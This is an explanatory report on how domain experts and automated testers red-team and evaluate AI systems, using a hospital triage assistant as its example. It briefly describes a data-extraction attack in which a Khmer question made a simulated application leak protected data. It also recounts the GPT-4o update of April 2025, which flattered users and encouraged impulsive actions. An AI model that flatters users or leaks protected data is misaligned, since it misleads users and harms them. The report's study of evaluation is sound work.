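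*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Their length ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some asked testers to make the system misbehave in any way they liked, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

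They then ran an experiment using language models instead of people as testers. A model rewrote five instruction texts that organisations had written for human testers, producing a version of each for every combination of three areas of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) and three levels of detail, 45 sets of instructions in all. The broadest level named only the area, and the most specific named one particular harm within it. Only the instructions varied between sets. For each set, a model wrote 100 test prompts, which were sent to five target models, and another model judged whether each response was harmful. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

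| Property of the instructions | Attempts that produced harmful output |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions differed by area of harm, which the averages do not show. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. Changing the area of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The number of failures testers find therefore depends on their instructions as well as on the system, so a developer should keep the instructions with the results.

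The results for examples and definitions are less certain. The experimenters assigned the area of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions were already in the original texts. Because there were only five texts, other features of those with examples could explain part of the difference. Length wasn't assigned either, and short instructions did better than long ones after controlling for the other properties.

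It is also unclear whether these findings apply to human testers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may trigger a model's tendency to refuse, but a nurse has no such tendency, and a clear definition might help her search. The success rate also counts harmful outputs rather than different kinds of failure, so instructions with examples could score well by producing the same failure repeatedly. To find out what works for nurses, an organiser could give half of them an open brief and half a specific one, then count the distinct failures each group finds.

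### A team that ran short of expert time

Experts can only follow good instructions if they have time. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a three-person team at a US university for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise university teachers on teaching. The team's domain experts were mainly consultants from the university's teaching centre.

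The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but recording might have put teachers off and damaged their trust in the service. They staged a few consultations with four participants instead, but this produced too few transcripts, and cleaning them took too much work. They then built a simulator that played a teacher with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer it in writing. This produced more than 130 dialogues, which was still too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style but had no time to check them directly.

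The experts found the simulator repetitive. One could do only two or three dialogues at a time before the problems began to repeat, and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. The same expert worried about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. The experts were more willing to help because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable working for a company.

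The team also needed criteria for a good answer, which a language model would apply to the chatbot's output. It held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to revise the developers' draft. The experts kept confusing judging the chatbot with judging the criteria. They couldn't see how changing the wording affected the scores, so they made only minor edits.

The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read each conversation in full, choose the relevant criteria and justify every score. This was so tedious that the developers and the language model took over the rating, although the model's scores could change when its prompt changed. The developers believed they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. A team in this position can check that belief with little work by having an expert and a developer grade the same 50 answers.

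The developers also doubted the importance of any criterion on which most scores were perfect, because it didn't help them compare models. For safety testing this is a mistake, since a later version may fail a criterion that every version passes today. The study covers one team at one university, but it shows how experts can gradually drop out of a project whose developers fully intended to rely on them.

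### Grading findings and measuring agreement

A tester has to record enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the finding and judge it. OpenAI usually asks for the prompt and response (or the whole conversation), the type of problem, a severity rating, and notes on how the tester reached it. For the triage assistant, the record would also include the vital signs and the software version. The graders then decide whether the behaviour was acceptable and, if not, how much harm it could do.

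If two graders apply different standards, the number of failures recorded depends on who grades. A developer then can't tell whether a new version is safer or just had a more lenient grader. The developer can address this by having at least two experts grade the same answers independently and measuring how far they agree.

Suppose that two clinicians grade 200 answers. Both reject 30, both accept 140, and each rejects another 15 that the other accepts. They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But each accepts most answers, so they would often agree even if their decisions were unrelated. Each rejects 45 of the 200 (22.5%) and accepts the other 77.5%. By chance alone, both would reject 0.225 × 0.225 = 5.1% of the answers and both would accept 0.775 × 0.775 = 60.1%, so they would agree on about 65.1%. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible:

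kappa = (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the second clinician had accepted all 200 answers without reading them, the two would still have agreed on 77.5%, but kappa would be 0. It also helps to look only at the 60 answers that at least one clinician rejected. Both clinicians rejected just half of these.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. How good this agreement is depends on what share of the responses each expert rejected. At 77% agreement, kappa would be 0.54 if each rejected half, but 0.28 if each rejected a fifth.

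Graders may still disagree after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chat-model responses on eight factors after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide, where a mistake could be fatal, than on those about attention-deficit disorder.

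Most of the disagreement came from different standards, not carelessness. One factor was whether the response made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses 2 out of 5 on this because the responses didn't explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of their ratings represents neither standard, and adding more psychiatrists would not settle which one the product should meet. It would be better to ask the graders whether the reminder is there, which they can all check, and have the developer and the experts decide separately whether to require it.

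Narrower questions seem to help experts agree. The developers of the rubric for *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, cut down its questions and arranged them in a fixed flow. Clinicians trained on the rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Language-model judges agreed with the clinicians about as well, so in this case experts could set the standard and leave much of the routine grading to a model. However, the clinicians rated different material from Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rubric caused the higher agreement. A narrow question can also raise agreement by leaving out something that experts care about.

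### From a finding to a repeatable test

Suppose a nurse types "I was sick and it looked like coffee grounds", and the assistant proposes level 4. The developer first repeats the input several times, since a single run can miss an intermittent failure. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times.

Someone then has to decide what the right behaviour is. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge after a red-teaming campaign, because existing policies may not cover a finding. Here two nurses might agree that the answer must be level 1 or 2. They write variants of the complaint with a misspelling, in Spanish, or in a relative's words. They also add a few harmless cases, such as a patient who scalded a finger making coffee, so that the assistant can't pass by treating every mention of coffee as an emergency. The developer runs the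 whole set before each release and withholds some variants from the engineers who write the fix, in case they correct only the wording they have seen.

OpenAI has done this on a larger scale. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write more prompts based on the testers' own, then checked automatically whether the system refused unacceptable requests or rewrote them adequately. After testers reported the imitated voices in GPT-4o, OpenAI built a test that detects when the model departs from the preset voice.

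Turning a finding into a test is easily overlooked when one group finds problems and another fixes them. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. This keeps testers from judging their own repairs, but someone still has to save the test. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the exercise is merely a performance unless the organisation tracks each issue, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix causes no new problem.

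Ren and colleagues' interviews show how testing can go wrong. Testing often began only after developers had finished the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. After five days of testing, one tester's manager hinted that the developers should be allowed to win. Another team found a flaw in the architecture of a weather-prediction system, but furious leaders ordered the team to stop, and the developers had no way to fix the flaw. Some testers could look only for words on a list, which for one government chatbot contained four to five thousand terms. Testers were often junior, and in one project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

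These recollections come from a small group, many with less than a year's experience, and they don't show how often companies lose findings. Some concern deliberate attacks, but the same pressures apply to a nurse who reports the coffee-grounds failure a week before launch. Ren and colleagues recommend involving testers throughout development, when changes are cheaper. Even then, an engineer may correct only that phrase without saving a test, and the failure may return when the hospital moves to a new model. The hospital should therefore name someone before the first session to turn each accepted finding into a test, with the authority to delay a release that fails it.

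## Whether domain experts find failures that others miss

A hospital that recruits nurses, briefs them and turns their findings into tests spends a good deal of money and clinical time. Four claims could justify this, and each needs its own kind of evidence: experts find failures, they find more than other testers do, they find different ones, or they find them earlier.

Suppose three nurses test the triage assistant for a day and report 12 distinct failures. This shows that nurses find failures, but to learn whether they find more than others would, the hospital needs a second group, such as three software engineers, working for the same time with the same tools. If the engineers also report 12, the nurses have not found more. But if only four failures appear on both lists, the two groups have found 20 between them, and the hospital would have missed eight without the nurses. To show that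 the nurses found failures earlier, the hospital would have to know when each one would otherwise have been found, perhaps through a later automated test or a patient's complaint.

There is plenty of evidence that experts find failures, but little that compares experts with other testers, perhaps because few teams that test language models include outside experts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people. One had worked with biologists on drug discovery, but none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming a language model.

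### Two medical exercises

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals to write 376 prompts for tasks that a doctor might give a chat model, such as summarising a patient's notes or suggesting a treatment. The researchers put each prompt to four versions of ChatGPT. Medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1%) inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy. GPT-3.5 gave 97 of these, GPT-4 gave 62, GPT-4 with internet access gave 67, and GPT-4o, which came out after the event, gave 77.

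For 81 prompts, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately and at least one later version did not. The paper's abstract gives this as 21.5% of GPT-3.5's appropriate answers, but 81 is 21.5% of all 376 prompts and 29% of the 279 that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because chat models can answer the same prompt differently each time and each prompt had three opportunities to get an inappropriate answer from a later version. The result is still a good reason to rerun old tests on a new model.

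Some of the failures took medical knowledge to recognise. One participant asked whether a woman with chest pain could be having a particular kind of heart attack if her heart tracing lacked its usual sign. GPT-4 with internet access said no, but a reviewer pointed out that the sign can appear on a later tracing. Other failures could be recognised without expertise. For example, GPT-3.5 gave 30 November as the due date for a patient whose last period began on 1 September. No group of non-clinicians worked separately, so it is unknown how many of the 303 inappropriate responses could be recognised without expertise, or how many engineers would have found on their own. The exercise shows that a mixed group that includes clinicians finds failures, but not that it finds more or different failures than a group without them. Because the participants were trying to expose failures, the exercise also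 doesn't show that a fifth of ChatGPT's medical answers were inappropriate in ordinary use.

In a second study, *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) interviewed specialists in LGBTQIA+ health and then wrote 38 prompts with clinicians from that field. Most prompts had two versions, one that mentioned the patient's identity and one that did not. Across four models, reviewers judged 43% to 62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't.

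These rates are more than twice those of the earlier exercise, but the prompts and most of the models were different, so specialist knowledge may not be the reason. The paired prompts are more informative. The models failed about as often when the prompt didn't mention an identity, so a developer who had tested only the versions that did might have mistakenly blamed prejudice for all the failures. The reviewers did find more severe bias in answers to the prompts that mentioned an identity.

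The specialists' knowledge is easiest to see in the choice of questions. One question is whether lesbian women need Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer. It was included because some people wrongly believe that women who have sex with women can't catch the virus that causes most of these cancers. A tester who shared this belief would have no reason to ask the question, and would mark a wrong answer as correct.

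### Singapore's red teaming challenges

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies to look for cultural bias in four language models. They came from nine Asian countries, and their instructions were to write as ordinary users, not attackers. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online version. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts the responses that testers flagged as biased and those that trained annotators accepted:

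| Testers | Flagged | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, in English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Experts, in regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Experts, total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60.4% |
| Online participants, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

The annotators accepted almost the same share of flags from the two groups, but this doesn't mean that both were equally good at finding bias, because a tester who flags only blatant cases can have a high share accepted and still miss most of the problems. Annotators accepted about 25 flags per expert and about six per online participant. The experts had half a day, while the online participants could log in at any time over 12 days, so comparing their rates would require knowing how long each online participant spent. The online participants also came from the region. Someone who grew up in Thailand has working knowledge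 of Thai culture, with or without a sociology degree, so the exercise compared scholars with other local people and had no group of outsiders.

The difference between languages is also hard to interpret. IMDA takes it as a sign that safeguards may work less well outside English, but notes that the testers' command of each language may have affected the results. The testers also gave each model different prompts. Staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English responses, while each country's annotator scored the responses in that country's language, so the difference may partly reflect stricter marking in English.

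The individual findings are better evidence for the value of local knowledge. One tester asked for a conversation among three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean reader would recognise a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name, each paired with the vice that a local stereotype assigns to that group. An engineer in California might miss the pattern. However, there are six ways to match three names to three offences, so a model that matched them at random would produce this result one time in six. The expert's flag is therefore a reason to run the prompt 50 times and count how often the stereotyped pairing appears.

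In IMDA's second challenge, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications, so its results can't be compared with those on bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data out of an application in English. When asked in Khmer whether it knew any special words, the same application revealed the data immediately. The exercise tested deliberate attacks, but an ordinary user could ask that question innocently. This is a single example, and IMDA's early account doesn't compare experts with anyone else. Finding the leak required only the ability to write Khmer, and an automated tester that translated its prompts might also have found it.

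### Evidence that experts find different failures

A small direct comparison supports the claim that experts and developers notice different things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience examined its answers about papers they had written, and a model developer also examined the system's answers. The scientists and the developer used 49 labels for kinds of error between them. They had 20 labels in common, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer.

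The scientists used 35 labels and the developer 34, but a team with only the developer would have missed 15 of the 49 labels used in total, or 31%. In one case, the system described how an array of microphones was tested before use. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail, but only the scientist could tell an engineer what was missing. The answer left out the main initial test, from which most of the lessons about improving the array had come, and the scientist classed this as an error of chronology.

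The comparison involved three scientists and one developer, so the differences may be between individuals as much as between professions. Different labels don't necessarily mean different failures, since two people can label the same failure differently. The scientists had also written the papers, an advantage few testers will have.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues then watched ten other scientists evaluate answers. The scientists readily noticed wrong or incomplete statements, and a list of error types seemed to help them find subtle fabrications and faulty citations they had overlooked. This agrees with the CheckList study, in which most of the gain came from giving testers a list of capabilities. Experts can therefore benefit from a developer's knowledge of how language models usually fail.

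Experts also judge answers by different criteria than other people do. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, lay users and five language models to write criteria for the same tasks. The experts' criteria were about facts and about misconceptions that could do harm later. The lay users' criteria were more about whether the answer was clear and usable, and the models' criteria were mostly about whether it followed the immediate instructions.

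All three sources wrote criteria twice, once after reading only the prompt and again after seeing a model's answer. The experts often produced their distinctive criteria at the first stage. After seeing the answer, all three sources shifted their criteria towards features already in it. Both groups of people also added criteria in response to errors or gaps, but the language models did not. For a triage assistant, this suggests asking nurses what a good answer must contain before showing them one. The study compared the criteria but did not count how many failures each set would catch.

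The kind of expertise also matters. In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification that contained three planted errors. Only the programmer noticed a weakness that would let an attacker send commands to the database. All three noticed an ethical problem, but one psychologist described the whole system of surveillance, including an opt-out buried in the text, while the programmer saw it as a problem with the user's experience. Nobody fully identified the third error, a contradiction between two requirements. Three readers of one document are weak evidence, but the example illustrates how a team of experts could still lack the expertise needed to find a particular failure.

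Job titles and self-descriptions don't reliably identify people with that expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for a local group of students with relevant training. The recruitment platform's category probably didn't make clear that "English language" meant linguistics. Organisers can check candidates' expertise before hiring them by testing them on a few cases with known answers.

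Some evidence suggests that a second expert adds more than a second language model. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that experts and language models identified in research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts named different, complementary ones. If testing a chat model works the same way, five automated testers built on similar models may miss the same failures. However, the task was to criticise research, and the study did not show that the pattern also applies to finding failures in a product.

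### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Evidence about timing is harder to collect because it requires a record of what testers thought before a release that later went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

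The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The user trial was also a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users may approve of a model that flatters them.

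OpenAI's own expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly named sycophancy, even though staff had discussed that risk for a while. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch the model.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday, three days after the release was complete, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

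The case is evidence that experienced testers can notice a problem before it shows up in measurements. But these testers were designers of model behaviour who knew OpenAI's rules for it well, so the case isn't evidence about domain experts in the sense of people who know a field of use. OpenAI later wrote that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A psychotherapist might have thought to test the model with a user seeking encouragement for a reckless decision, but there is no record of one doing so before this launch.

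Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers say "slightly off" about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would give eight correct warnings and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of the warnings would be right. A company would not want to cancel a launch on that basis, but it could spend a few days testing whatever bothered the testers.

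OpenAI said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early version for users who want to give feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not expected this update to matter much.

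### Involving experts during development

In principle, experts can find problems earliest if they take part while developers are still choosing the data. The best-known evidence is a 2021 study by Sambasivan and colleagues, who interviewed AI practitioners in fields such as health and agriculture. They described "data cascades", in which an early problem with data goes unnoticed and causes failures much later. Practitioners traced some cascades to developers who had made decisions about data without enough knowledge of the field. The interviews predate today's chat models and rely on people's explanations of what went wrong. They make it plausible that early involvement helps, but they don't measure how many failures it prevents.

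More recent evidence is mixed. Szymanski and colleagues spent 12 weeks following a university team that consulted teaching experts early and repeatedly. When the experts later used the chatbot itself, they reported several usability problems, but their feedback led to no major change in the structure of the evaluation criteria. The earlier workshops may have already settled the important questions. It is equally possible that experts who had helped write the criteria no longer saw what was missing from them. A second group of experts, new to the project, could have helped distinguish these explanations.

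### When experts miss errors and models find them

Language models can now find some errors better than individual experts can. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected long answers to difficult questions in several fields, with notes on where each answer went wrong. The medical questions came from a collection of exam questions, and the researchers deliberately favoured ones that an older model, GPT-4, had got wrong. They then compared a single clinician with newer models on 222 answers, of which 160 were flawed:

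| Tester | All answers judged correctly | Flawed answers caught | Right error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clinician | 57.7% | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025 | 84.2% | 78.1% | 66.2% |

The clinician's result is worse than it looks, because someone who rejected every answer without reading it would have judged 72% correctly. The clinicians could consult the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, so haste is not an obvious explanation. But most of them trained in the UK and the questions follow American practice, which may explain some of the disagreement. The questions had also been public for years, and o3-mini may have been trained on some of them. Several clinicians together might have done better than one. On a separate set of arguments about surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians matched the reference judgement for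 91.1% of sentences.

In other fields, experts did at least as well as the models. An expert in Lojban, an invented language with few speakers, judged 92.3% of sentences correctly and named the right error in 86.7% of the flawed ones, well ahead of every model. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones may have closed the gap. Experts and models both had the most trouble with arguments that reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, such as a correct verdict that a program is broken with the wrong line given as the cause. Programmers identified the flaw in 26.4% of these arguments, and o3-mini in 23.6%. A nurse and an automated checker could therefore both miss a triage assistant's bad reasoning when its urgency level is right, and the same reasoning could then lead to the wrong level for the next patient.

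Experts also miss mistakes when they check a model's judgements instead of making their own. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in a language model's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off. If a hospital lets a model grade the triage assistant and asks nurses to check the grades, the hospital should plant some wrong grades to find out how many the nurses notice.

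For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished research problems with answers that nobody could guess or look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50. Its score was lower at first, but when the organisers took the apparent failures back to the specialists, several turned out to be due to subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In all of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with the model's.

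Even an expert who is among the best in the world can write an answer key that contains errors. A good way to check the key is to have a strong model solve every case independently, then re-examine each case where the model's answer differs from the expert's. This check can't reveal errors that the expert and the model share.

Such an audit still needs someone to decide which answers are right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists re-examined disputed answers from their own subfields in several collections of test problems. They sorted the cases into mistakes by the model, mistakes by the automatic grader, and faults in the problem or its reference solution. In two of the collections, they also repaired faulty problems where they could, for example by adding a missing condition. Developers who relied on the original answer keys would have counted some correct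 answers as failures.

### Which parts of the expert's role models can take over

Experts in mental health often disagree about the right answer, whereas a calculation can settle a physics problem. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians judged chatbots' conversations with teenagers, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, mostly because they differed on when a criterion applied at all. Where clinicians disagree, a model that matches one's ratings will contradict another's, and better calculation will not resolve the disagreement.

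Once clinicians have set a standard, however, a model can do much of the routine grading, as in VERA-MH. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a model's safety ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinician's. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), VERA-MH's model judges agreed with clinicians overall but were only moderately good at detecting responses with a high potential for harm. Those are the responses a hospital most needs to catch, so high average agreement is not enough reason to remove clinicians from the checking.

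Automated testers can also follow a simulated patient through many sessions, which experts can't do by hand. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a tool that did this and showed that one company's chatbot received high ratings from patients but also had many bad outcomes. The clinicians who saw the results considered this kind of long-term risk hard to detect in any other way. One of them recognised the pattern from early in their own career, when clients had enjoyed the sessions without getting better, and could explain why a friendly chatbot might produce it.

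There is least evidence about whether domain experts help in choosing what to test. A red teamer whom Ren and colleagues interviewed argued that experts have to supply the first cases and principles in a new field, because an automated tester has no data or examples to start from. This is one practitioner's opinion from 2025, and current models contain enough medical knowledge to suggest a test case about vomit that looks like coffee grounds without a nurse's help. They are less likely to suggest a case based on the tablet in one waiting room that cuts off complaints after 200 characters, unless someone who has worked there supplies that detail.

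## Building test sets that differ from the training data

Developers can build a shifted test set by altering data they already have or by using data recorded under other conditions. If the tablet in a waiting room cuts off complaints after 200 characters, a developer can cut every complaint in an existing test set at that point and run the triage assistant again. The effect of another town's patients is harder to reproduce, because the developer doesn't know in advance how they differ and needs records from there. Developers can also learn a good deal by dividing or reweighting the original test set.

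### Holding out a site, region or period

The simplest method is to keep all the records from one hospital, region or year out of training and test the model on them. If a developer instead splits images from five hospitals at random, every hospital contributes to both training and testing, and a model that relies on one hospital's scanner mark will still score well.

Training on pooled data from several hospitals can reward a model for recognising where an X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from US hospitals. The networks often did worse at hospitals whose X-rays were not used in training. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the others,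 so recognising the system helped to predict the disease.

This effect can be large. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients at hospital A are ill, and 20 of 1,000 at hospital B. A model that ranks patients only by hospital, with everyone from A above everyone from B, has an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled patients but 0.5, no better than chance, within each hospital.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with domain experts to assemble ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in real applications. One contains about 456,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect whether each shows a tumour. Developers train the model on images from three hospitals and test it on images from the other two. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training and got 96.6% accuracy on new images from the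 training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. On another WILDS dataset, a model that identifies land use from satellite images scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

These figures show that large drops in performance happen, but not how often, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets partly because they showed such drops. They left out several others, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places, because the shift made no appreciable difference to performance.

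Results on WILDS have improved unevenly since then. On the tissue images, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 96.7% for a newer training method, against 88.7% for standard training of the same network. The satellite images remain harder. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the best methods reached 69.2% on familiar data but 42.8% in the worst region in later years. That experiment used one medium-sized type of model, so larger models may do better.

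Public benchmarks also have a newer problem, which Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) describe in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Training collections gathered from the web cover so many kinds of image that they may already include the ones that are meant to be new in a benchmark. A hospital's unpublished records are a safer source of test data.

Testing at a held-out site can reveal a problem that nobody thought to list. It doesn't identify the cause, and the results are weak evidence of how a model will perform at another site, since results at the two held-out hospitals in the tissue experiment differed by 11 points. The site also stops being an independent test once the developer uses its results to choose between models.

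### Altering inputs in a controlled way

A tester can check whether a model relies on the scanner mark by pasting the mark onto X-rays of healthy patients and erasing it from those of ill patients. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. A developer can reproduce that fault by converting every temperature in the triage test set to Celsius without changing the unit label. A high fever then appears as 39 °F, which the assistant should question.

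Alterations can also vary in strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers with changes that increase continuously, so a tester can find roughly where a model begins to fail. For the triage assistant, the developer could cut the complaints at 400, 200 and 100 characters.

Altered data tests only the changes the tester thought of, and good results on it may not carry over to real changes of setting. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand corrupted images and still fail on images from a different collection. They also cite a training method that made models more robust on a standard set of photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images. An alteration can also change the right answer, as with CheckList's invariance tests. If a complaint loses the words "and now I can't feel my legs", the assistant can't know about that symptom, so the fair test may be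 whether it notices that the text is incomplete.

### Splitting results by subgroup

A developer can find some failures without collecting new cases, by calculating accuracy separately for each subgroup. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst. For the satellite model it was 32.8%, and an average over all regions would not have shown this.

The developer has to know which groups to separate, and domain experts can help. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the condition, so a model that relies on the tube will miss patients who still need a diagnosis. A clinician might think of comparing ill patients with and without tubes, but someone must then record which images show a tube.

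A model's score on its worst group is unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 groups, and the test set has ten cases per group. The chance that at least one group scores 70% or lower is about 77%, even though the model is equally accurate on all of them. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) describes this problem in the WILDS wildlife photographs, where some camera locations have only a handful of images, and therefore reports an average over locations with at least 50. This makes the figure more stable, but it no longer reflects failures at locations with fewer images.

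A program can also search for groups where errors cluster by trying every combination of recorded attributes, such as women over 70 whose X-rays came from a portable machine. This can find combinations that no expert suspected, but not groups defined by something nobody recorded. It will also produce false alarms. Among 200 groups of 50 cases, all with a true accuracy of 90%, about five will score 80% or lower by chance. The developer should therefore collect new cases from the worst groups before trying to fix anything.

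### Changes of mix and changes within groups

A model may score lower at a new site because the site has more of the kinds of patients it already diagnosed less accurately, or because it is less accurate there on the same kinds of patients. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones. At the first hospital, 90% of patients are younger, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. At the second hospital, only 40% are younger. With the same accuracy in each age group, the model would score 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80% there, but it scores 72%. Of the 20.5 points it lost, 12.5 come from the different mix of ages and 8 from lower accuracy within the age groups.

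To write this for any number of groups, let p and q be a group's share of cases at the old and new sites, and let a and b be the model's accuracy on that group at each. Adding up over the groups gives:

total drop = Σ (p − q) × a + Σ q × (a − b)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within groups.

The two parts need different fixes. The 12.5 points come from the difference in patients' ages, and could have been predicted by splitting the first hospital's results by age. To reduce them, the developer can train on data from more older patients, or the second hospital can use the model only for younger ones. The other 8 points come from some other difference at the second hospital, so more data from the first may not help. Someone who works at the second hospital has to find out whether the cause is the scanner, the way staff record symptoms, or the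 standard for making the diagnosis. A scanner setting may be easy to correct, but a different diagnostic standard requires new labels.

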